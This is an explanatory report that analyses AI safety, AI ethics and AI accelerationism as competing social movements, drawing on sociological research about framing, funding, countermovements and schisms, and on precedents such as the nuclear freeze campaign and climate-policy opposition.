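# AI safety and AI acceleration as competing social movements

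## The three communities and the terms used to study movements

AI safety and AI acceleration are rival positions in the dispute over how to build and govern artificial intelligence. AI safety advocates fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they want limits on its development. Accelerationists expect great benefits from AI and want it to develop faster, with little regulation. A third community, whose subject is AI ethics, objects to the harm that AI systems already do, and its members often quarrel with both camps. The dispute has become expensive. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, put the spending of AI-focused super PACs on the US midterm elections of November 2026 at $72.3 million. (A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.)

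Sociologists have spent decades studying contests between opposing movements, including the American fights over abortion, guns and climate policy. They have terms for how movements describe a problem, find money and recruits, provoke opponents and split. Many of these terms apply to AI, but some fit badly, partly because so many of the people who want AI companies restrained work for them.

### The three communities

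The AI safety community consists of people and organisations whose chief concern is catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The community's core claim is that AI may become powerful enough to escape human control before anyone knows how to make it reliably safe. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compared belonging to it with being a progressive or a conservative, because people belong through shared fears and not formal membership. Its members include computer scientists and law professors, and many came through effective altruism (EA), the movement for doing the most good by evidence and reasoning. They typically demand binding rules for the few companies that train the most capable models, usually known as frontier labs. Some want a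 pause or an outright halt to AI development.

The AI ethics community consists mostly of researchers, rights advocates and investigative journalists, who are chiefly concerned with present harms such as bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp present the position of one group in this community, the European advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch. They argue that the problem is the imbalance of power between corporations, governments and the people whom AI systems affect. Their demands include assessments of a system's impact on fundamental rights and a say for the communities concerned. AlgorithmWatch investigates, among other things, algorithmic discrimination, the working conditions of people who train AI, and the spread of data centres across Europe. Müller and Spielkamp do not dismiss long-term risk, but they object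 to the share of attention and money that speculation about superintelligence receives.

Accelerationists believe that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects incumbent firms and that slowing down would help China. In the United States, their main demand is federal preemption, a federal rule barring states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Most of the camp's influence comes from venture capitalists, company founders and sympathetic officials. The camp also includes effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement begun in 2022 whose followers see faster technological progress as a moral good, though many accelerationists have never used that label.

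Dividing the field into three communities is a simplification. Gage counts six factions in American AI politics, and the hardest to place among the three is the group Gage calls AI Populists, who think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. On that point they resemble the AI ethics community. Yet the campaign finance tracker that Gage relies on lists their super PACs as "pro-safety", alongside committees that draw on money from the AI lab Anthropic.

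### Frames

In the study of movements, a frame is a shared account of what is wrong, what people should do about it and why they should act. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), the standard survey of the idea, divides framing into three tasks.

Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and assigns blame for it. People who agree on the problem may still disagree about the blame. Benford found that the peace groups of the 1980s all feared nuclear war but blamed the threat variously on moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, the geopolitical order, or one or both superpowers. Such a disagreement among people on broadly the same side is called a frame dispute. AI safety and AI ethics advocates have a similar dispute. Both distrust the AI companies, but safety advocates see the danger in what the technology may become, while ethics advocates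 see it in who already holds power over whom.

Prognostic framing proposes a remedy. According to Benford and Snow, some research suggests that a group's diagnosis narrows the remedies its members find reasonable. That would help explain why people who expect an uncontrollable machine see a rights assessment as irrelevant, while people who have watched an algorithm discriminate see a treaty on superintelligence as an evasion. Activists also rebut the remedies others propose, which sociologists call counterframing. Most of Müller and Spielkamp's position paper is counterframing against the expected-value argument that a small chance of extinction outweighs every present concern.

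Motivational framing gives people reasons to join a movement. Benford identified four kinds of reason among nuclear disarmament activists: the severity of the threat, its urgency, the efficacy of action, and propriety, or duty. The more activists stressed the severity and urgency of nuclear war, the less they believed their actions would help, and they made up for this by appealing to duty. AI safety advocates face the same risk when they warn of extinction within a few years.

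A frame's power to persuade is called its resonance, which depends on its credibility and salience. A frame is credible when the group's claims are consistent with one another and with its conduct, when people can point to events that seem to support it, and when people respect its speakers. It is salient when it touches beliefs central to the audience's lives, matches their everyday experience and fits the stories of their culture. Safety advocates gain credibility from their speakers, some of whom build AI themselves. Peace groups benefited similarly from former defence insiders such as Daniel Ellsberg. But people who keep building a technology they call potentially lethal lose credibility because their conduct is inconsistent with their claims. Opponents of data centres can appeal to everyday experience more easily than people who warn about superintelligence, because people can live near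 a data centre. Benford and Snow offer most of these propositions as hypotheses, and the evidence they report is uneven. When they wrote, many studies had confirmed that a frame does better when it fits the stories of its audience's culture, but few had examined consistency or frames that failed.

Movements also adjust their frames to win people over, a process called frame alignment. It takes four forms:

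- Frame bridging links two compatible frames that had no connection. In 2026 safety money went to Republican candidates who shared populist worries about Big Tech.
- Frame amplification dramatises a belief that the audience already holds. Accelerationists who present regulation as a gift to China are drawing on ordinary American patriotism.
- Frame extension stretches a group's concerns to take in those of possible recruits, as when AlgorithmWatch affirms that long-term risks matter too. Studies cited by Benford and Snow link extension to internal fights over purity and turf.
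- Frame transformation replaces an old understanding with a new one. Frazier describes a change of this kind in effective altruism, which began as a way of thinking about charity and turned into a concern with threats to humanity's survival.

### Resources and opportunities

Until the 1970s, most American theories held that movements grew out of grievances, when people suffered, came to share a belief about the cause, and rose up. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) doubted that grievances explained much, since several studies had found little link between deprivation and protest. They were willing to assume that any society contains enough discontent to supply a movement, provided someone organises it and pays for it. One of their cases is the campaign for Medicare, public health insurance for elderly Americans. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO,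 the trade union federation, organised senior citizens to press for the programme only after the bill was before Congress.

Their theory, resource mobilization, therefore explains which movements grow in terms of money, labour, skills and organisation. Adherents believe in a movement's goals, and constituents provide it with resources. A movement organisation is a formal group that pursues the movement's goals, such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Conscience constituents give resources but would not benefit directly if the movement succeeded. McCarthy and Zald had in mind people such as the white Northern liberals who supported the Southern civil rights movement. They predicted that well-off conscience adherents would give rise to new organisations however poor the intended beneficiaries were.

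A foundation that pays for research into biased welfare algorithms is clearly a conscience constituent. Donors to AI safety are harder to classify, because if their efforts to prevent human extinction work, they benefit along with everyone who gave nothing. Many of these donors, however, are influenced by longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. On that view, the main beneficiaries are people not yet born, who cannot contribute money or labour, so the movement depends entirely on conscience constituents.

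McCarthy and Zald called their theory partial. They based it on American cases, mostly from the left, and largely omitted the wider political setting. Other theorists studied that setting through the concept of political opportunity, meaning political conditions that make a movement's success more likely, such as divided elites or new allies. Simin Fadaee, in a chapter of Derichs and Fennert (2014), *Women's Movements and Countermovements*, describes such conditions as resources that lie outside the group. Kriesi's *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements* gives the underlying claim that social change affects protest indirectly, by rearranging existing power relations. For an AI example, Müller and Spielkamp point to a fellowship programme of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, which placed a fellow with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich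 then became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. The placement depended on resources, while the Senate's sudden interest in AI was the opportunity. The concept is easy to misapply, because almost any circumstance can be called an opportunity once a campaign has succeeded.

### Countermovements

A countermovement is a movement that forms to oppose the aims of an existing one. Movements that look likely to win tend to provoke countermovements. The most influential account is a 1996 article by the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg, who define countermovements as networks that are concerned with many of the same issues as the movements they oppose, compete with them for the attention of the press and public, and make rival claims on the state.

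According to Fadaee's chapter in Derichs and Fennert, Meyer and Staggenborg expect a countermovement to arise when the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten the interests of some part of the population, and political allies are available to help the opposition organise. People who merely dislike a movement's aims have no reason to organise if it has no prospects, and people with a grievance but no allies may never get beyond complaint. Meyer and Staggenborg add that opposition is more likely to last when its leaders can present the conflict as one over larger values. Investors who want lighter rules on software are an ordinary interest group, but they begin to form a countermovement when they say that they are defending human progress.

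The AI dispute meets the conditions fairly well. Frazier reported in 2024 that officials in the United States, Britain and the EU had taken up concerns that began in the AI safety community. Binding rules would have cost developers and their investors money. Allies were available too, and by 2026 the accelerationist network Leading the Future was running one committee for Democratic candidates and another for Republican ones. It is less clear what the accelerationists were reacting to. *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, a paper on groups that oppose climate policy, argues that state action is an especially strong trigger, because a law imposes costs and gives opponents a target. If the same holds for AI, accelerationists should have mobilised more in response to bills than to activists.

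Once both sides exist, each helps to keep the other going. Staggenborg (2024), in *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*, traces this over half a century. *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court decision that legalised abortion nationwide, was a victory for the abortion rights movement but energised its opponents. The abortion rights movement then stayed active largely because anti-abortion activists kept attacking. After the Court's 1992 *Casey* decision, which upheld *Roe* but allowed new restrictions, both sides eagerly claimed to have lost, since threats bring in supporters. When the Court overturned *Roe* in 2022, the roles reversed. Abortion rights supporters mobilised, and the anti-abortion movement, having achieved the aim that united it, began to disagree about whether to seek state bans, restrict travel between states or expand help for families.

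When one of two opposing movements loses in one venue, it also looks for another where it is stronger, and the other side has to follow. After *Roe*, anti-abortion activists asked Congress for a constitutional amendment, failed, and turned to state legislatures, the courts and the streets outside clinics. After the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in 2022, much of the fight moved to state ballots. Voters in Kansas, a Republican state, rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. In 2023 abortion rights supporters put a measure before voters in Ohio, also a Republican state, and won. Meyer and Staggenborg (2008), in *Opposing movement strategies in U.S. abortion politics*, found from newspaper records of events between 1959 and 1996 that activists respond to their opponents' moves as well as to political openings. Accelerationists are making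 the same kind of move by campaigning for preemption. State legislators were passing AI laws, so the industry's allies asked Congress to take AI regulation away from the states.

Opposing movements may not stay evenly matched. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, a study of American gun politics, found that both sides grew during policy fights, but the side with steadier revenue grew for longer.

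### Influence, schism and radical flanks

Lasting influence here means a law, institution, budget or routine that a movement wins and that survives a change of government or public mood. An open letter that gets a week of newspaper coverage does not count, and neither does the election of a sympathetic politician unless it leads to something durable. Britain's AI Security Institute is a better candidate. A Conservative government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in July 2025, under Labour, it launched an international fund for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human goals. The change of name shows that an institution can survive while its purpose shifts.

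A schism is a split in which part of a group leaves to form or join a separate one, so factions that disagree but stay together have not had a schism. The American campaign against the death penalty had two wings, one seeking abolition and the other trying to save clients one at a time in court. Benford and Snow note that the wings kept dealing with each other because each knew it needed the other. The hostility between AI safety and AI ethics advocates is not a schism either, since neither community broke away from the other.

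The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's most confrontational members do to its moderates. For example, activists who blockade an AI company's office may make a lobbyist promoting a modest bill look reasonable, but they may also make everyone who shares their fears look dangerous.

### Are these movements at all?

Whether the three communities count as social movements depends heavily on the definition. McCarthy and Zald defined a social movement as any set of opinions in a population that favours changing some part of the social structure, even if no organisation represents it. All three communities meet this definition, but it is so broad that almost any group would. The political scientist Sidney Tarrow required a collective challenge by people with a common purpose and solidarity, who keep up their interaction with elites, opponents and authorities. The historical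 sociologist Charles Tilly looked for a sustained campaign, a repertoire of familiar actions such as rallies and petitions, and public displays of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.

The difficulty in calling these communities social movements is how few people they mobilise. PauseAI and similar groups use the methods Tilly attributes to social movements, but on a small scale. Accelerationists have online followers and money in Washington but no tradition of marching. Ethics advocates publish investigations and press for legal safeguards, as human rights organisations do. In 2024 Frazier thought it an open question whether AI safety was a collection of people with vague worries or a movement able to mobilise popular support. Since then, the clearest popular mobilisation over AI has been against data centres, and AI safety advocates can take little credit for it. By Gage's count, voters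 went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026.

Three other descriptions compete with "movement", and each implies something different about how these communities should behave.

An epistemic community is a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem's causes and remedies and pass them to officials. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, whom Frazier quotes, apply the term to AI safety and note that its members work across the tech industry, universities and policy organisations. If they are right, the community's influence should come through advisory posts and staff jobs, be greatest when officials are unsure what to think, and depend little on public opinion. That influence should be fragile, since a new government can consult other experts. Senator Heinrich's fellow fits this description well, but tens of millions of dollars in election spending does not.

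An industry lobby's positions should follow the interests of the firms that fund it, and its activity should rise and fall with the bills that affect them. The accelerationists look like such a lobby, since their Leading the Future network received $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. But a lobby can be part of a movement. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) describes the opposition to climate action in the United States as a loose alliance of corporations, trade associations, think tanks, foundations and public relations firms. It argues that ideology drove the opposition as well as profit, with roots in Western ranchers' hostility to federal land rules and in free-market economics. If accelerationism is similar, it should outlast any particular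 bill. Leading the Future ended the 2026 campaign with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028, which is some evidence that accelerationism will last.

Critics also describe AI safety as a lobby. Müller and Spielkamp argue that distant catastrophe is a convenient worry for AI companies because it threatens neither their business models nor their investors' returns. Accelerationists have a related complaint, that safety rules would shield the leading firms from competition. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours binding rules on frontier labs. The gift counts somewhat against Müller and Spielkamp's argument, because such rules would bind Anthropic now, but it doesn't answer the accelerationists, because a rule that burdens a large firm can burden its smaller rivals more. Anthropic's support for a measure that hurt it more than its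 competitors would count against the accelerationists' complaint.

The last description is of a professional field funded by donors, with salaries, training programmes and a few large funders. Its growth should follow the funders' wealth more closely than public alarm, and a funder's change of mind should do more damage than a lost vote. Müller and Spielkamp cite a 2023 estimate that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. McCarthy and Zald would have seen such a field as a form a movement can take. They called organisations that raise money mainly from sympathetic outsiders and use few volunteers "professional" movement organisations, and assumed that these, like any others, put their own survival first.

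None of these descriptions easily fits the insiders who work at AI companies. In AI safety, the challengers overlap with their target, whereas the classic picture of a movement separates them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers gave money to super PACs that support rules on companies like theirs, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI helped fund another committee allied with those super PACs. Goldstone (2004) argued that scholars had overemphasized movements' role as outsiders, because politically active groups more often use protest as one tool among several. This argument helps explain lobbyists who sometimes march, but it is less helpful for a researcher who fears the product, is paid to improve it and donates part of their salary to the campaign to regulate it. Frazier thinks the presence of such people should make outsiders take the warnings more seriously,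 since insiders know the technology best and have the most to lose from strict rules. Insiders can also put pressure on their companies by resigning, which most activists cannot do.

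## What studies of earlier movements found about lasting influence and splits

Sociologists have checked some of these ideas against the records of earlier movements, most of them American. Their findings allow only rough predictions about AI, partly because the researchers mostly studied people who marched, went on strike or boycotted, and few people in the three AI communities do any of that.

### Which groups won

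For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson studied what became of 53 randomly sampled groups that had challenged established powers in the United States between 1800 and 1945. He measured success in two ways. A group won acceptance when its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate voice for the people it claimed to represent, and it won new advantages when those people received benefits it had sought. This gave four possible outcomes: full response (both), collapse (neither), co-optation (acceptance without new advantages) and preemption (new advantages without acceptance). Gamson's term "preemption" is unrelated to federal preemption of state laws.

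*The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, reports that 58 percent of the groups Gamson studied won acceptance, new advantages or both. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998) notes that the successful groups tended to pursue a single issue, reward members with benefits that outsiders could not get, use disruptive tactics, and have a centralised, bureaucratic organisation. To count as bureaucratic, a group needed only a written constitution, a list of members and three levels of internal division. Groups that tried to remove their opponents, rather than only change what they did, were less likely to win. The 43 percent that went through a formal schism were also less likely to win, although it is hard to know whether the schism or the failure came first, since a losing group has more to quarrel about.

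Other sociologists reanalysed Gamson's published data. Steedly and Foley (1979) found that success depended most on having goals that left the opponent in place, then on the number of allies, then on the absence of factions. Mirowsky and Ross (1981) agreed about goals and schisms. They also found that centralised, bureaucratic organisation helped groups win acceptance but not new advantages.

Jack Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis was the most serious challenge to Gamson's findings. Goldstone found that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on whether it won, and argued that national crises determined the outcome. Gamson had also found that political crises seemed to matter, so the dispute is over whether a group's own actions matter too. The sample of 53 groups is too small to settle this. Because all the reanalyses used that same sample, their agreement about schisms and goals is weaker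 evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward criticised the emphasis on organisation on different grounds. They studied the protests of the Great Depression, the civil rights movement and the welfare rights movement, and concluded that poor people win concessions by withholding something that institutions need, such as their labour, rent or obedience. They argued that building a membership organisation takes time and energy away from disruption, and that wealthy patrons support such organisations only as long as they help prevent unrest. They also held that governments usually withdraw concessions once the turmoil subsides. If so, much of what Gamson counted as success would not count as lasting influence.

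### When movements change policy

Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, reviewed 45 articles from five leading sociology journals, which examined the influence of 54 movements or movement organisations. They judged the influence strong in 18 cases, moderate in 20, weak in 12, absent in three and negative in one. In 47 of the 50 cases of positive influence, the effect depended on something else, typically a favourable political alignment.

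These figures probably overstate movements' influence. Journals publish findings of influence more readily than findings of none, and 40 of the 54 cases concerned a single policy at a particular time. The sample also leans towards very large movements. Only three of the 24 analyses of labour, Black civil rights and feminism found weak influence or none, compared with 13 of the 30 analyses of other movements, which are much closer in size to the AI communities.

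Amenta and colleagues divide lawmaking into agenda setting, the content of a bill, its passage and its implementation. Protest has the most influence on the agenda, partly because the skills that attract supporters differ from those that move a bill. The Townsend Plan, a campaign that began in 1934, demanded a pension of $200 a month for older Americans and quickly gained almost a million members, but it could not present coherent testimony to Congress. Opponents used the $200 demand that had attracted members to discredit the more modest bill the campaign sponsored. The Ku Klux Klan's language of "us" and "them" likewise recruited members but reduced its influence in elections. A warning of human extinction could similarly draw committed people into AI safety while making a bill about testing and disclosure sound like a front for something larger.

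The Townsend Plan did better in elections. Its support helped the candidates it endorsed, and once in office they raised spending on old-age programmes. Amenta and colleagues think electoral work matters more than researchers have recognised, because politicians fear losing their seats far more than they fear a crowd in their offices. They also find that movements rarely succeed on issues that divide the main parties, involve a great deal of money or power, concern the military, or attract very strong public opinion. Frontier AI involves both large sums of money and the military.

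A movement's lasting gains are those that continue unless someone acts to stop them. They usually require a major law and an agency to enforce it. Hearings and symbolic resolutions are much easier to win, but people also forget them much more easily.

These findings apply better to AI safety and AI ethics advocates than to accelerationists. Amenta and colleagues define political movements as efforts to correct a lack of power by mobilising ordinary citizens, and exclude business groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members already have access.

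### Patrons and radicals

McCarthy and Zald had expected well-off outsiders to bring new organisations into being. J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested this on the civil rights movement in *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986) by combining newspaper records of protest with data on grants. Contrary to the theory, mobilization came before outside funding, according to a summary of the result in *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides, so patrons were responding to a movement that already existed.

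Once patrons began giving money, they favoured professional organisations with paid staff over the groups organising protests. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that patrons had channelled the movement more than they had bought it off. Professional organisations were well placed to defend the movement's gains, but the shift towards them may have hastened the decline of protest.

Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, gives funders a larger and less benign role. The NAACP, the oldest of the large civil rights organisations, gave up an early campaign against racial violence and turned to education. Francis traces the change to its biggest funder, the American Fund for Public Service (the Garland Fund). In this account, the funder changed the organisation's goals as well as its methods. The two findings can both be true, because an organisation that depends on one funder is less able to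 refuse a funder's wishes than a movement with many funders.

In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream* (1988), Herbert Haines concluded that militancy had increased the income of moderate civil rights organisations. He tracked the main organisations' outside income from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, corporations and government, as Morgan describes in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990). The NAACP is the clearest example. White authorities in the Deep South treated it as intolerably radical in the 1950s, but it came to look moderate after younger groups began sit-ins. Contributions to the NAACP grew tenfold over the next several years.

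Haines had no similar movement without radicals to compare with the civil rights movement. Donors in the 1960s had other reasons to give, including the violence they saw on television and the civil rights bills before Congress, so donations would probably have risen somewhat even if every activist had been a moderate.

In experiments with 2,772 people, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) described an animal rights or climate movement and varied whether it had a radical faction. Participants supported the moderate faction more when a radical one existed, because the contrast made the moderates seem less extreme. Radical tactics, such as damaging property, produced this effect, but a radical agenda did not.

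Willer and Feinberg, working with Chloe Kovacheff, had earlier found that extreme protest actions made people identify less with the cause, which looks like the opposite result. Their six experiments, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, covered animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump protests. The results are compatible if people judge a movement by its radicals when they see only one group, but judge the moderates by contrast with the radicals when they see two. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues got more mixed results in *The Radical Flank*, using invented newspaper articles. In a British experiment about a university's catering, with 485 people, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In an American experiment about fracking, with 455 people, it only lowered support for the radicals.

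Reading a short article is very different from giving money or voting, and evidence from real campaigns is less encouraging for radicals who turn to violence. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Contemporaneous Armed Challenges*, compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns against governments between 1900 and 2006 and found that having armed groups fight alongside them did not help. Armed groups were also associated with lower participation, which reduced the chance of success. But Chenoweth and Schock review work on the American women's movement in which radicals strengthened moderates, and in Texas the moderates gained access to politicians by publicly distancing themselves from the radicals. This suggests moderates benefit most when they can show that they are separate from the radicals.

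### Why groups split

Deborah Balser (1997) thought disagreement alone could not fully explain schisms, since people in movements nearly always disagree and usually stay. She compared conflict inside four organisations: the American Federation of Labor, the Sierra Club, Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. In the sociologist Kelsy Kretschmer's summary, Balser identified these outside pressures: changes in political opportunity, repression, outside resources and relations with other organisations. As political opportunities closed for SDS, which opposed the Vietnam War, one wing became more willing to use violence, and the disagreement over tactics became much harder to contain.

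Balser chose organisations that had serious internal conflict, so her comparison cannot show how many others faced the same pressures without splitting. The Czech environmental group Hnutí Duha does fit her account. After a conservative party won the 1992 election, the group faced government harassment, lost public support and funding, and later split along ideological lines.

New opportunities can divide a group too, because they force it to take positions. *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019) describes two early schisms in the National Organization for Women. Some members left after it endorsed abortion rights, and a faction from Ohio founded the Women's Equity Action League. Others left when it backed the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have invalidated labour protections that their unions had fought for. A schism does not always ruin the group that people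 leave, since the National Organization for Women still became one of the best-known organisations in American feminism.

Robert Benford's 1993 study of the nuclear disarmament movement examines quarrels between already separate peace groups in Austin, Texas. The groups argued about the causes of the arms race, the remedy, and how to present the issue so that people would respond. Arguments over presentation determine whom a movement tries to recruit. Benford found that these arguments, which he called frame disputes, damaged some groups and helped others. A dispute can drain volunteers, or it can leave each group with a clearer identity and its own supporters.

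This is one researcher's account of one city. Benford (1997) later criticised the framing literature, including his own work, for producing many descriptions of particular movements but few systematic comparisons. Nobody has established how often a frame dispute leads to a split.

### What became of the nuclear freeze

The campaign those Austin groups belonged to is the closest precedent for a movement that asks governments to stop building a dangerous technology. It called on both the United States and the Soviet Union to halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, and three peace organisations published the call in April 1980. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg and the activist George Sommaripa planned to win over peace groups first, then major interest groups, then the general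 public through an education campaign, and only then to enter electoral politics. But supporters put a freeze resolution on the ballot in western Massachusetts that November, to the dismay of the campaign's leaders.

By the end of 1982, voters had approved measures supporting a nuclear freeze in nine of the ten states that voted on them. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, after amending it so that a freeze would lapse if arms reductions did not follow. Later that month the House released money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. Supporting the freeze had become a way for politicians to show concern without giving up a weapon. *Peace through strength* (Peterson 2011) describes how the Reagan White House raised abortion and school prayer to try to separate conservative Christians from the secular activists who ran the freeze campaign. Reagan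 also proposed a defence against missiles as an alternative to the freeze.

By the 1984 election public concern had moved to the economy, and the freeze did not decide the vote. Meyer (1993), in *Institutionalizing Dissent*, uses the freeze campaign to explain how American political institutions cope with dissident movements, and attributes the campaign's decline more to those institutions than to its own mistakes. In the United States a movement can find allies in Congress quite easily, but those allies control what happens to its demand once they adopt it. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, which draws on surveys of American peace organisations in 1988 and 1992, found that they had generally moved away from describing the problem in terms of a freeze.

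*The Outcomes of Social Movements* credits the nuclear freeze campaign with softening Reagan's hostility to the Soviet Union and pushing him towards arms talks, which led to a treaty in 1987. But Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow by then, and it is hard to separate his influence from that of the protesters. One of the campaign's organisations became Peace Action, which still exists. In Gamson's terms the freeze comes closest to co-optation, because politicians accepted the campaign as a legitimate voice but gave it little of what it asked for.

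### The opposition to climate policy

Climate policy is the best-studied case of organised opposition. Dunlap and McCright write in *The Climate Change Denial Campaign* that global warming reached the American public agenda in the late 1980s, when the scientist James Hansen told the Senate that it had begun. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990, and the Rio Earth Summit took place in 1992. Conservative think tanks mobilised against climate policy in the 1990s, which fits Meyer and Staggenborg's view that opponents organise when a movement seems to be succeeding.

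McCright and Dunlap (2000), in *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem*, found three claims in what prominent conservative think tanks had published on their websites: the evidence for warming was weak or wrong, warming would be beneficial if it happened, and the proposed remedies would do more harm than good. The claims do not depend on one another, so a politician could give up the first and keep the third. Conservative think tanks also had links to more than 92 percent of 141 environmentally sceptical books published in English between 1972 and 2005.

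McCright and Dunlap's later article *Defeating Kyoto* argued that this movement was a major reason the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions. The think tanks had been working since 1990, but the Republican takeover of Congress in 1994 greatly increased their influence. The argument is plausible but probably too strong. In July 1997 the Senate resolved by 95 votes to none that it would not accept a treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Conservative think tanks are unlikely to have persuaded all the Democrats who voted for the resolution.

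In a 2014 study, Robert Brulle identified 91 American organisations that opposed climate action, with a combined income of just over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. Most of them worked on many subjects, and Brulle could not separate out what they spent on climate. The sum is therefore better evidence of their capacity than of the budget for climate denial, which is how newspapers often misread it. Think tanks, trade associations and advocacy groups with secure incomes could take up a new subject whenever it threatened their supporters, so the opposition did not have to start from nothing. Brulle and Aronczyk also describe a network of blogs and media outlets that repeated the opposition's claims.

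### Eight predictions

These studies suggest what to look for in the AI cases.

1. Groups that ask for specific changes and leave their opponents in place will win more often than groups that seek to displace them, and groups that split will win less often. The evidence is one sample of 53 American groups, none later than 1945.
2. Campaigns will put AI on the agenda more easily than they pass or enforce laws, and will pass laws mainly where officials already lean their way. This has the broadest support, from dozens of studies, though most concern large American movements.
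3. Outside money will follow mobilisation and favour professional organisations, which will protect gains but protest less. This rests on one American movement.
4. Confrontational groups will help moderates when the public can tell them apart, and will hurt the cause when it cannot. The evidence on income comes from the civil rights movement alone, and the evidence on public support mostly from experiments in the United States and Britain.
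5. Schisms will follow changes in outside conditions, such as new money, a lost ally or a forced choice, more closely than they follow the depth of disagreement. Balser compared four American organisations, and the Czech case adds one more.
6. Frame disputes will persist among people who fear the same thing, and will strengthen some groups while weakening others. Benford studied one American city.
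7. Politicians who adopt a movement's demand will dilute it, and public pressure will fade before anything binding passes. The nuclear freeze is a single American campaign.
8. Opponents will draw on organisations that already exist, dispute the problem as well as the remedy, and gain most when a friendly party controls Congress. The evidence concerns one issue, mainly in the United States.

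## How donors and training programmes built the AI safety community

Jenkins and Eckert found that outside money reached the civil rights movement after people had mobilised. AI safety grew in a different order. When ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention in late 2022, the community already had research institutes, a billionaire donor and programmes that turned students into paid researchers. But it had almost no public following, and many of its members thought politics was futile.

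### From a web forum to funded institutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, hoping to build a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky later concluded that such a machine would probably be deadly unless someone first worked out how to control it, and the institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took up that problem. Yudkowsky's essays on the subject appeared on LessWrong, a web forum about rational thinking. Many leading safety researchers credit those essays, or Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. (Transformer is an online publication about AI, funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, which is also the largest donor to AI safety.) The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Bostrom's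 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* brought the same worry to a much wider readership.

Effective altruism (EA) supplied the AI safety community with recruits and then money. In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, went to an EA conference expecting to hear about malaria nets and found that most people wanted to discuss AI. The people Matthews met included Amanda Askell, a philosophy student who is now responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model Claude; Chris Olah, a Google researcher who later co-founded Anthropic; and Buck Shlegeris, a PayPal engineer who later founded Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) writes that it was a mistake to think they were wasting their careers.

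The main donor was Open Philanthropy, which was created to give away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety research at $1.2 million in 2015, $43.2 million in 2017 and a peak of $81.7 million in 2021. Although Open Philanthropy feared reckless AI development, most of the 2017 total was a single $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, which later released ChatGPT.

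Other grants created new institutions. Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million over two years to a new centre for safety research at Berkeley in 2016, and in 2019 it committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University in Washington. McCarthy and Zald's expectation that well-off sympathisers would create organisations fits AI safety better than it fitted civil rights. LessWrong users had been debating the dangers of AI for years before these grants, but donors paid for most of the jobs in AI safety.

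### From reader to researcher

In April 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a study of how the community recruits people and produces knowledge. It opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds forums that debate the future of AI and takes a job building language models. The student reads safety papers on those forums in the evenings.

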